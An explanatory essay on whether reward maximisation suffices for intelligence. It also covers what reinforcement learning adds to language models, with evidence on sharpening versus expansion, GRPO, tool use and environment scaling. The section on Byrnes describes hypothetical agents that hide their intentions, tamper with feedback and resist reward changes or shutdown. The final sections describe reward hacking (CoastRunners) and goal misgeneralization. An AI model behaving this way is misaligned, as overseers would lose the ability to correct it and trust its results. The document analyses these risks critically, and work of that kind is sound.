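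No reward function can reproduce that reversal, because an expected sum of rewards always obeys independence. Engineers and regulators often set limits of this kind, which is a reason not to dismiss the company as irrational. Completeness is also open to doubt, since a person may be unable to rank justice against mercy. Bowling and colleagues establish which goals the reward hypothesis covers, but it is not clear that all of people's actual goals are among them.

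Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that agents should instead receive several separate rewards, one for each thing that matters. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting rules out some reasonable compromises. For example, suppose a car has three driving styles, which score as follows:

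| Style | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has a weight of $w$ and safety a weight of $1-w$, Fast earns $10w$, Careful earns $10(1-w)$ and Balanced earns 4. For any $w$, either Fast or Careful earns at least 5, so the car never picks Balanced. But someone who wants a score of at least 3 on both speed and safety would always pick Balanced.

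A designer could solve this by rewarding each trip with the lower of its two scores, which is still a single number. This does not work when the requirement concerns an average over many trips, as the taxi company's risk limit does. A single number also cannot represent a strict priority, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, when both can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Using several rewards solves the problem in at least one setting, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room task, one reward could count left doors and another right doors, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned some of each.

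Vamplew and colleagues add that learning about each objective separately has two practical advantages. The agent can adapt almost at once when its owner's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only seen a single combined reward has to learn again. The agent that learns separately can also explain a decision by showing which objective it gave up in favour of another. Silver and colleagues would answer that solving the general problem of maximising one reward also solves special cases such as this. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, since a method for any number of rewards also works for one.

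Critics also cite biology to explain why they doubt that any one signal combines an animal's drives. Hunger, thirst and pain act on different timescales, and food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. But a reward can depend on the state. If the state includes how hungry the animal is, a single reward function can assign food a high value before a meal and almost none after it. Changes in the value of food relative to water therefore don't rule out a single reward, though they do suggest that animals did not evolve around one simple signal.

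These objections do not refute the premise about a single number if the aim is only to produce one intelligent agent. Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. The limits of a single reward matter more for an agent meant to pursue people's actual goals.

### Whether a rich environment makes general abilities necessary

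Silver and colleagues first describe a squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger. To eat through the year, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff other squirrels about them. Their most extreme example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry stone and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

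"Reward is enough" argues that the abilities that make up intelligence would arise without a designer specifying them, and that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities, because the difficulty of maximising reward comes from the world and not from the reward. This goes further than the claim that a designer can obtain any behaviour by rewarding it.

Reward maximisation is also meant to explain social intelligence. Game theorists usually look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead treat other agents as part of one agent's environment. Anticipating and influencing those agents brings more reward, so a good learner will come to do both, and may also learn to bluff, hide information and act unpredictably.

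"Reward is enough" argues that an agent that maximises its own reward, treating other agents as part of its environment, can do better than one that plays an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. However, an opponent who is also learning will soon play rock less often.

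The best evidence Silver and colleagues offer is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together and found new openings. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills in chess. They acknowledge that board games are far narrower environments than the natural world.

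One weakness of the argument is that earning high reward may take much less intelligence than earning the maximum. An agent would surely need great intelligence to collect as many pebbles as physically possible, but it might collect a good many just by walking up and down a beach. In the earlier video-app example, the best policy at a discount factor of 0.9 was to show clickbait forever, which requires no understanding of anything. For general abilities to develop, each additional ability must add enough reward to be worth learning.

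Bacteria are another example, since they live in the natural world and reproduce very successfully without language or planning. Silver and colleagues have a possible answer, because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. A bacterium has few senses and few possible actions, so by their definition its environment is different from the squirrel's. But this definition makes it harder to say in advance which environments are rich enough.

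Abel and colleagues ask separately whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour. An agent might in principle respond well by looking up stored answers. Silver and colleagues argue that a rich world prevents this. A person may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, farm or hunt, and face locusts or war. No agent can store what every possible life would require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. They make an exception for knowledge an agent needs before it has had time to learn, such as how a newborn gazelle can run from a lion. That knowledge has to come from evolution or, in a machine, from the designer.

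Vamplew and colleagues do not deny that collecting pebbles could lead to far-reaching intelligence, but they object that this would be dangerous. As an agent gains abilities by pursuing a narrow goal, it can sacrifice more to that goal. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

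### Whether an agent can learn these abilities in time

Even if high reward requires general intelligence, an agent may never develop it. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience learning will take, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

One such environment is a corridor of 20 rooms with two doors in each, where the agent gets a reward only if it chooses correctly every time, and gets no feedback until the end. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. With 40 rooms they succeed about once in a trillion, so an agent making a thousand attempts per second would wait about 35 years on average for its first reward. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

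Silver and colleagues think agents have sources of information besides the reward. An agent can learn which observations tend to come before reward and treat them as early signs of success, as Q-learning did with the Hooked viewer. It can learn to predict the results of its actions and use the predictions to plan. It can also watch others, as a baby watches its mother. These methods help when there are hints along the way, as there usually are, but the corridor has none. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent in a very long stream of experience cannot learn without intermediate feedback.

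Silver and colleagues suggest treating reproductive success as a reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. On this view, evolution seems to show that maximising reward can produce general intelligence. But evolution took billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, so it is little evidence that engineers could do the same with the resources they have. Vamplew and colleagues also distinguish evolution from the minds it produced. Evolution selects only for reproduction, whereas an animal has many drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, and need not have any idea of reproduction as a goal.

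More recent systems succeed partly because they start from human examples. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, was first trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. This shows that reward can greatly improve an agent that has already learned from human examples and whose work is easy to check. It is unclear whether reward alone would have been enough, for AlphaProof or for pretrained language models.

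### Whether the thesis can be tested

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He complained that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and keep asserting that reward is enough because known solutions are consistent with it.

The complaint is strongest against Silver and colleagues' statement that we can *understand* intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward, because for any behaviour, somebody can construct a reward that it maximises. They know this, so they insist that abilities arise without a specially chosen reward. But they define a good agent as one that performs well at maximising reward, perhaps using algorithms nobody has discovered yet. If an agent in a complex world fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that the algorithm was too weak or the world too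 simple.

One reply is that the paper was not meant as a theory that makes predictions. Course slides from McGill University describe it as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as a single formulation of the problem of intelligence. In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Stephen Hanson told Sutton that it seemed like a white paper. On this reading, the paper should be judged like a research programme, by whether it leads to useful research, and its vagueness matters less.

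Their conjecture about learning agents can be made more precise, though. If the choice of reward hardly matters, agents trained with quite different rewards in the same complex environment should develop similar abilities. Researchers could fix the environment, the algorithm and a list of abilities in advance, then vary the reward and check whether the agents develop similar abilities from that list. A clear failure would not refute the conjecture for every possible algorithm, but repeated failures with agents that earn high rewards would be strong evidence against it.

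### The era of experience

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025), who both co-wrote the earlier paper, turned its general argument into a plan. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI has relied too much on human data. They think imitation can make a system competent at what people already do, but probably not superhuman at many important tasks, and that the supply of high-quality data is running out. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and describe four changes.

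Agents would learn from long *streams* of experience. A chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next, while a health assistant could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and learn which advice worked. Besides conversing, agents would act on the world directly by operating computers, laboratory equipment or telescopes. They would reason in whatever way proved effective in experience, which might not resemble human thought. Their rewards would be *grounded*, meaning they would come from the consequences of their actions.

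Grounded rewards are the main departure from RLHF, in which a person compares two answers before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy whose merits the judge fails to see. Grounded rewards can still involve people. Someone who bakes a cake, eats it and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it. Other possible grounded rewards include exam results, heart rate, profit, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels.

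However, a person who wants to get fit does not want an agent that maximises heart-rate readings and nothing else. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that users can steer. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and selects or combines grounded signals to suit the user's goal. The user's reactions then train this network. They describe the result as optimisation on two levels, which one can write as

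$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_\phi)\big], \qquad \text{where } \pi_\phi \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\, r_\phi(x_k, g)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is the user's stated goal, $x_k$ is the set of signals at step $k$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward network with adjustable settings $\phi$. The agent learns the policy $\pi_\phi$ that maximises the reward from this network, and the settings change to improve the user's feedback $F$.

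For example, suppose the user asks to get fitter, and the network first scores each day by adding the steps walked, in thousands, to the hours slept. A day with 20,000 steps and five hours' sleep scores 25, while a day with 10,000 steps and eight hours' sleep scores 18, so the agent encourages long walks at the expense of sleep. If the user reports exhaustion and the network responds by counting each hour of sleep five times, the scores become 45 and 50, and the agent changes its advice. Silver and Sutton hope that a little user feedback can redirect a great deal of automatic learning in this way.

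Silver and Sutton also see this as a safety benefit. People could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, and an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. An agent that keeps learning could also notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. Experiments such as drug trials take time, which might limit how fast AI can improve itself. Silver and Sutton admit that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which do not think in human terms may be harder to understand.

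By early 2026 Silver had started a company to pursue this programme. The company's stated goal is to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge by itself.

### Byrnes's criticism of the steerable reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents. But Byrnes does not think anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people.

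The central objection is that a method for choosing between rewards doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous. In the fitness example, an agent powerful enough to force the user into a routine of 20,000 steps and eight hours' sleep would score 28 under the original weights and 60 under the corrected ones. Both scores are higher than any it could achieve by giving advice. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give the agent a reason to prevent those signs from reaching the network. Byrnes thinks the same problem affects every signal on Silver and Sutton's list and any mixture of them.

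Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing such problems and correcting the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works today. Engineers see a program do something silly, change the reward and train it again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat the correction as one more obstacle. If it expects people to change its reward or switch it off when they see what it is doing, it has a reason to hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it. The method would keep producing better and better products until it failed, and by then it might be too late to repair.

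An agent may also resist a change to its reward because of what it has already learned to value. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. They would find the drug very rewarding, but they decide based on what they care about now, which includes not becoming addicts. An agent that protects its present goals in this way is a problem for the programmer, who can no longer steer it by adjusting the reward.

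An agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from maximising heart rates or profits is likely to be ruthless because it would lack the sources of decency that people and language models have. Most people cooperate partly because they want to be liked and to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to social drives built into the human brain. Language models learn much of their ordinary decency from human text. The reward-maximising agent would learn what people feel, but only as useful information. Byrnes believes that some reward function, perhaps one modelled on human social drives, would produce a capable and caring agent, but reports that nobody has found it.

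Rewarding only short-term results would make elaborate schemes less attractive, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a chief advantage of their agents. Another possible reply is that companies will have to solve the problem to make useful products, because customers will not buy agents that cheat them. Byrnes expects companies to fix the faults they can see, but this would not fix an agent that has learned to hide its faults.

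Sutton replied to Byrnes on the social network X in April 2025. That September, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference in the city that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from doing so. This claim does not address how to write a safe reward function.

The disagreement is about whether people will discover a bad reward while they can still change it. Silver and Sutton describe how user feedback could correct the reward, but give no reason why a highly capable agent wouldn't tamper with the feedback. Byrnes argues from imagined cases in which the agent plans far better than its makers and has learned hardly any of its behaviour from people. The danger is smaller for an agent that starts as a language model and undergoes limited reinforcement learning, and it grows as more of the agent's behaviour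 comes from reward.

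## What reinforcement learning has added to language models

Researchers can partly measure how much of a language model's ability comes from reward by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model nearly always scores higher on the kind of task it practised. This may be either because training made it reliable at problems it already solved occasionally or because training gave it new abilities.

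The argument that reward is enough assumes that an agent can acquire general abilities from a feasible amount of experience. But if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model limits which abilities it can produce, and new ones have to come from elsewhere, such as more pretraining.

### Telling the two outcomes apart

The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

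$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large $k$, the score shows how many problems the model can solve at all if somebody lets it keep trying.

Here is an invented test with three problems. The columns for A, B and C give the chance of success on each attempt.

| Model | A | B | C | pass@1 | pass@100 |
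|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 0.001% | 7% | 62% |
| After sharpening | 80% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 27% | 37% |
| After expansion | 30% | 5% | 5% | 13% | nearly 100% |

*Sharpening* has made the model far more reliable on problem A but has almost eliminated its occasional successes on B. *Expansion* has made it possible for the model to solve problem C. A benchmark that reports only single attempts would rank the sharpened model first.

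Whether a problem is out of reach is a matter of degree. The base model solves C once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 100,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so any claim that reinforcement learning has expanded what a model can solve is relative to a number of attempts. The relevant number depends on the user. Someone with a program that checks answers can run the base model 100 times and keep whatever passes, but someone asking for medical advice needs the first answer to be right.

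### DeepSeek-R1 and the challenge to it

The dispute started with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually simple training method. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers, because its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, as is usual in RLVR, and also rewarded answers that followed the required layout.

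The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO, compares the 16 answers with one another. The update for answer $i$ is proportional to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one a push of −0.58.

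During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several of its answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" jumped. DeepSeek concluded that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and did poorly at ordinary writing, so DeepSeek added example answers and reward models when training R1, the released model.

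A starting score of 15.6% means the base model already solved some of these problems some of the time, so the rise to 77.9% could be sharpening, expansion or both. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared publicly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each against a version trained with RLVR on mathematics, programming or problems with images.

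With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models. The base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, even where the trained models had started nearly 30% ahead. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) kept rising, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

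A model with 128 tries can hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the problems that the models solved least often. The base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such school maths problems and 5 of 6 from AIME. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which are harder to get right by luck because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

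For comparison, Yue and colleagues looked at *distillation*, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger one. Distillation did raise scores at large $k$. They concluded that, with current methods, the reasoning of RLVR models comes from the base model and stays within its limits. They suggested that larger runs, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might get past those limits.

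### Why mathematics mostly shows sharpening

The GRPO formula explains much of this result. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 98% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, but only 19% of the time for one it solves once in ten. The model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its range, as in the corridor of 20 rooms with a reward only at the end. Each success on an easier problem also makes one way of solving it more likely and the others less likely, which is why rare solutions disappear.

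Verma (2026) describes reaching this limit in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs. Training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in whole code repositories became stable, but the model did not learn. The project then switched to distillation from a stronger teacher model.

Two later studies examined what changes in a model when reinforcement learning improves it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied small models with 1.5 billion parameters using a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Reinforcement learning on maths problems substantially changed roughly ten features. The ones it strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas.

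When the researchers added those features to the base model by hand, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed far less under a grader that ignored layout. Much of the early gain therefore came from formatting answers so that the grader could find them. Du and colleagues also collected 29 school maths problems that a related model got right only after training, but its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

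Layout cannot explain all of the improvement on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with four billion parameters on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They generated each answer with the base model while running the trained model alongside it, and used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

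Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later substitutions contributed more. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce their effect. Sharpening in the most literal sense, sampling from the base model so that its already likely outputs became even more likely, did not reproduce it either and brought no consistent improvement on AIME.

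This result refines the sharpening account. The base model can finish a good solution once it is on the right track, but it would usually have made a few key decisions differently. Reinforcement learning changes those decisions but also makes the model's solutions somewhat less varied. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

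### Exceptions for long and staged training

Longer training can improve more than the layout of answers. Du and colleagues resumed a run that had apparently levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps. Accuracy under the grader that ignored layout rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they call a modest but real gain in reasoning. Because this is accuracy at a single attempt, the gain doesn't show that the model could solve problems previously out of its reach.

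Staged training offers clearer evidence of expansion. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each of three rounds by giving the model 256 attempts at every training problem. They picked 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, had a teacher model write solutions to them, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that enough groups of attempts contained both right and wrong answers.

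Combining reward with a few solutions from a teacher raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models and three maths benchmarks. Plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions gave the models a first success to build on, which the reward could not provide. The gain is therefore evidence for combining imitation with reward, rather than for reward alone.

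Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that sharpening can produce expansion when a problem has several steps. Suppose a solution needs five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole solution succeeds with probability $0.3^5 = 0.0024$. If the success rate for each step rises to 70%, that probability becomes $0.7^5 = 0.168$. Over eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution rises from about 2% to 77%.

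To test this, the researchers invented algebra-like systems that could not have appeared in the pretraining data. They rewarded the models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The gains were uneven because training for the highest average reward made the models worse at some individual skills.

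Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new capability. Under the strict definition this is less clear, since a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would still find a solution within 128 attempts about 27% of the time. This objection matters less as the chain of steps gets longer. A chain of 100 independent steps succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts if each step is 90% reliable, but 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable.

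### Tool use

Using tools could further change what reinforcement learning adds to a language model, because the environment supplies information the model lacks. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it makes.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction. The researchers started with a language model with seven billion parameters and a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. They trained one copy to imitate 200 worked examples and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions, rewarding it for the exact answer. They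 then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 test problems in each of three categories. Two of the categories involved searching and allowed up to five rounds of interaction. The table counts the problems each model solved at least once.

| Test problems | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning, against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
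| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On chained searches, the curves show the opposite pattern to those for mathematics. The base model was slightly ahead at one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the reinforcement-learned model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead kept growing. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when the task requires gathering information in sequence.

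The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The net gain of four problems comes from five gained and one lost, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. None of the training involved mathematics, yet six problems in the mathematics row were gained or lost, which suggests how noisy the counts are. A problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts and so looking unsolvable. The version trained with a bonus for exploring gained four chained-search problems and lost three.

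The evidence is stronger for the comparison with supervised learning. The reinforcement-learned model solved nine chained-search problems that the supervised model did not, and the reverse was true of only one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Imitation had also made the supervised model's searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a problem, it tried about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 for the reinforcement-learned model. More varied demonstrations might have done less damage.

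Zhai and colleagues explain their result as *reweighting*, in which training shifted probability towards strategies that the base model already used. The clearest change was in how the model reasoned about the paragraphs it found. Neither the base model nor the model trained with reinforcement learning gained much from more than two rounds of searching. Wang and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which a chain of steps succeeds more often because each step is more reliable. The tool-use and mathematics results may therefore differ less in their mechanism than in how many steps the tasks have.

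### What a large run adds

Most of these experiments used small models and short training. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes a run closer to the frontier. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. About two thirds of the training tasks were programming, and the rest included office work, visual design and cybersecurity. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, Pro's average score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7.

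Grading attempts took a significant share of Pro's budget, 12.7%, compared with 43.8% for producing them and 43.5% for updating the model. Because tests show whether code works but not whether it is good, for many tasks Xiaomi had another model inspect a whole group of attempts, rank the ones that passed and disqualify any that involved cheating. In a comparison on Flash without this grading, attempts quickly grew longer until many hit the length limit, and progress became hard to sustain.

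The run also shows how much reinforcement learning depends on what comes before it. Pro first went through pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, a further stage with many recordings of agents at work, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The 30 reinforcement learning steps in Xiaomi's published timeline used at most 3.7 billion tokens each, for a total of about 0.4% of the pretraining tokens.

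Xiaomi's previous Pro model scored 19.0 on the same benchmark. The new one scored 58.4 before its large reinforcement learning run began, so roughly three quarters of the improvement between the two generations came from something other than that run. This split is approximate because the test conditions may have differed and the recordings of agents may partly reflect earlier reinforcement learning. The scores are also averages over single attempts, so they show a large practical gain but not whether it is sharpening or expansion.

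### More worlds or more practice

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a laboratory can add to train an agent further. For an agent that manages a calendar, more *attempts* means booking the same meeting again. More *tasks* means giving it other goals in the same program, such as cancelling a meeting. More *environments* means changing the rules, for instance by using a program that has other commands and reports errors differently. The paper argues that only new environments train an agent to work out unfamiliar rules, because one fixed strategy is enough while the rules stay the same.

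He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each of the three is worth. They took the error to be $L = -\log(\text{success rate})$, varied one quantity $D$ at a time over a 32-fold range, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of $D$ removes, $K$ is a constant and a larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement. For a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics and code, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments thus removes about 25% of the removable error, doubling the tasks 16%, and doubling the attempts 7%. Halving the error would take about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks or 545 times as many attempts.

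The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and task type that He and colleagues tried. Extra tasks helped very little when there were few environments. Most of the benefit came from adding truly different worlds, such as another code repository or website, and less came from varying the tools within one. Allocating the budget this way was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of generating more attempts. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the exact exponents may not hold for frontier systems, and the researchers vouch only for the order.

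### Tasks that an agent can repeat

New environments are useful for this kind of training only if somebody can score what happens in them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that scoring is hard for creative writing and open-ended questions, which can have several good answers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must also be *grindable*, meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Programming qualifies because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository. Buying something online is just as easy to check, but a shop will block a thousand bots that try the same checkout. Building a company, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election takes months, and nobody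 can rerun events with one decision changed to see what made the difference.

GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem. A court case provides only one attempt, so GRPO has nothing to compare it with. Other algorithms compare a single attempt with a predicted reward, but they need many similar cases before the prediction is useful.

Simulation can make some tasks repeatable. Patel cited computer use as an example of slow progress and expected it to speed up once AI systems could build convincing copies of common applications. Xiaomi now does much the same for office tasks. Its agents create realistic files, databases and local imitations of workplace software, all of which the company can reset after each attempt. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 82.0 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, close to the 83.4 that Xiaomi reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Elections and courts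 are much harder to imitate because the simulation would have to predict how people respond.

For tasks that nobody can simulate, laboratories have to hope that practice on other tasks carries over. Patel describes their central bet as the idea that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving. The evidence so far is for transfer between similar tasks. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and tested it with three others. Average accuracy with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, but the tasks were still programming. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, practice at searching had no measurable effect on performance in mathematics.

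Xiaomi itself did not rely on transfer for every task. For open-ended tasks where it could not design a reliable reward, it trained teacher models on demonstrations and distilled their abilities into the final model. Patel's evidence against broad transfer is thin. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on texts longer than those they trained on, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

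### The route this evidence supports

All of these models had been trained before reinforcement learning began, so none of them tests whether reward alone could produce general intelligence. They do show why engineers don't rely on reward alone. A model that never succeeds gets no learning signal, and pretraining or a teacher's examples supply the first successes. The version of the argument that fits the evidence is that pretraining provides broad but unreliable abilities, and reinforcement learning makes them reliable enough to combine.

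That is a weaker claim than "reward is enough", but it doesn't imply that reinforcement learning can achieve little. On a task with a hundred steps, a model that usually gets each step right is likely to fail, and making it almost always right can let it succeed. A laboratory can also use the improved model to create harder tasks or better demonstrations for the next one, which may then not have the same limits.

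He and colleagues' results lend some support to the idea that rich environments produce general abilities, since variety in the environments helped more than repetition. However, engineers could copy, reset and score these environments. It is still uncertain whether skills learned there extend to founding a company or winning an election, and researchers have so far measured transfer only between similar kinds of work.

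## When the reward departs from what was meant

An agent that practises on scored tasks gets better at scoring well, which may not be what its designers wanted. For training to give people what they want, the designers' intention, the reward function they write, and what the trained agent comes to pursue must all agree. The reward function may leave out part of what the designers intended, and the policy that training produces may leave out more.

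*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows that an agent can learn unintended behaviour during training even when the reward is exactly what the researchers meant. The researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in training favoured one over the other.

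### Rewards that stand in for a goal

A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that designers use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Designers use passed tests as a proxy for working code, minutes watched for enjoyment, and a reward model's score for the judgement of people, who may disagree. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace several faults of language models, such as a bias towards long answers, to the gap between the proxy and good reasoning.

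The standard example of *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. People play it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

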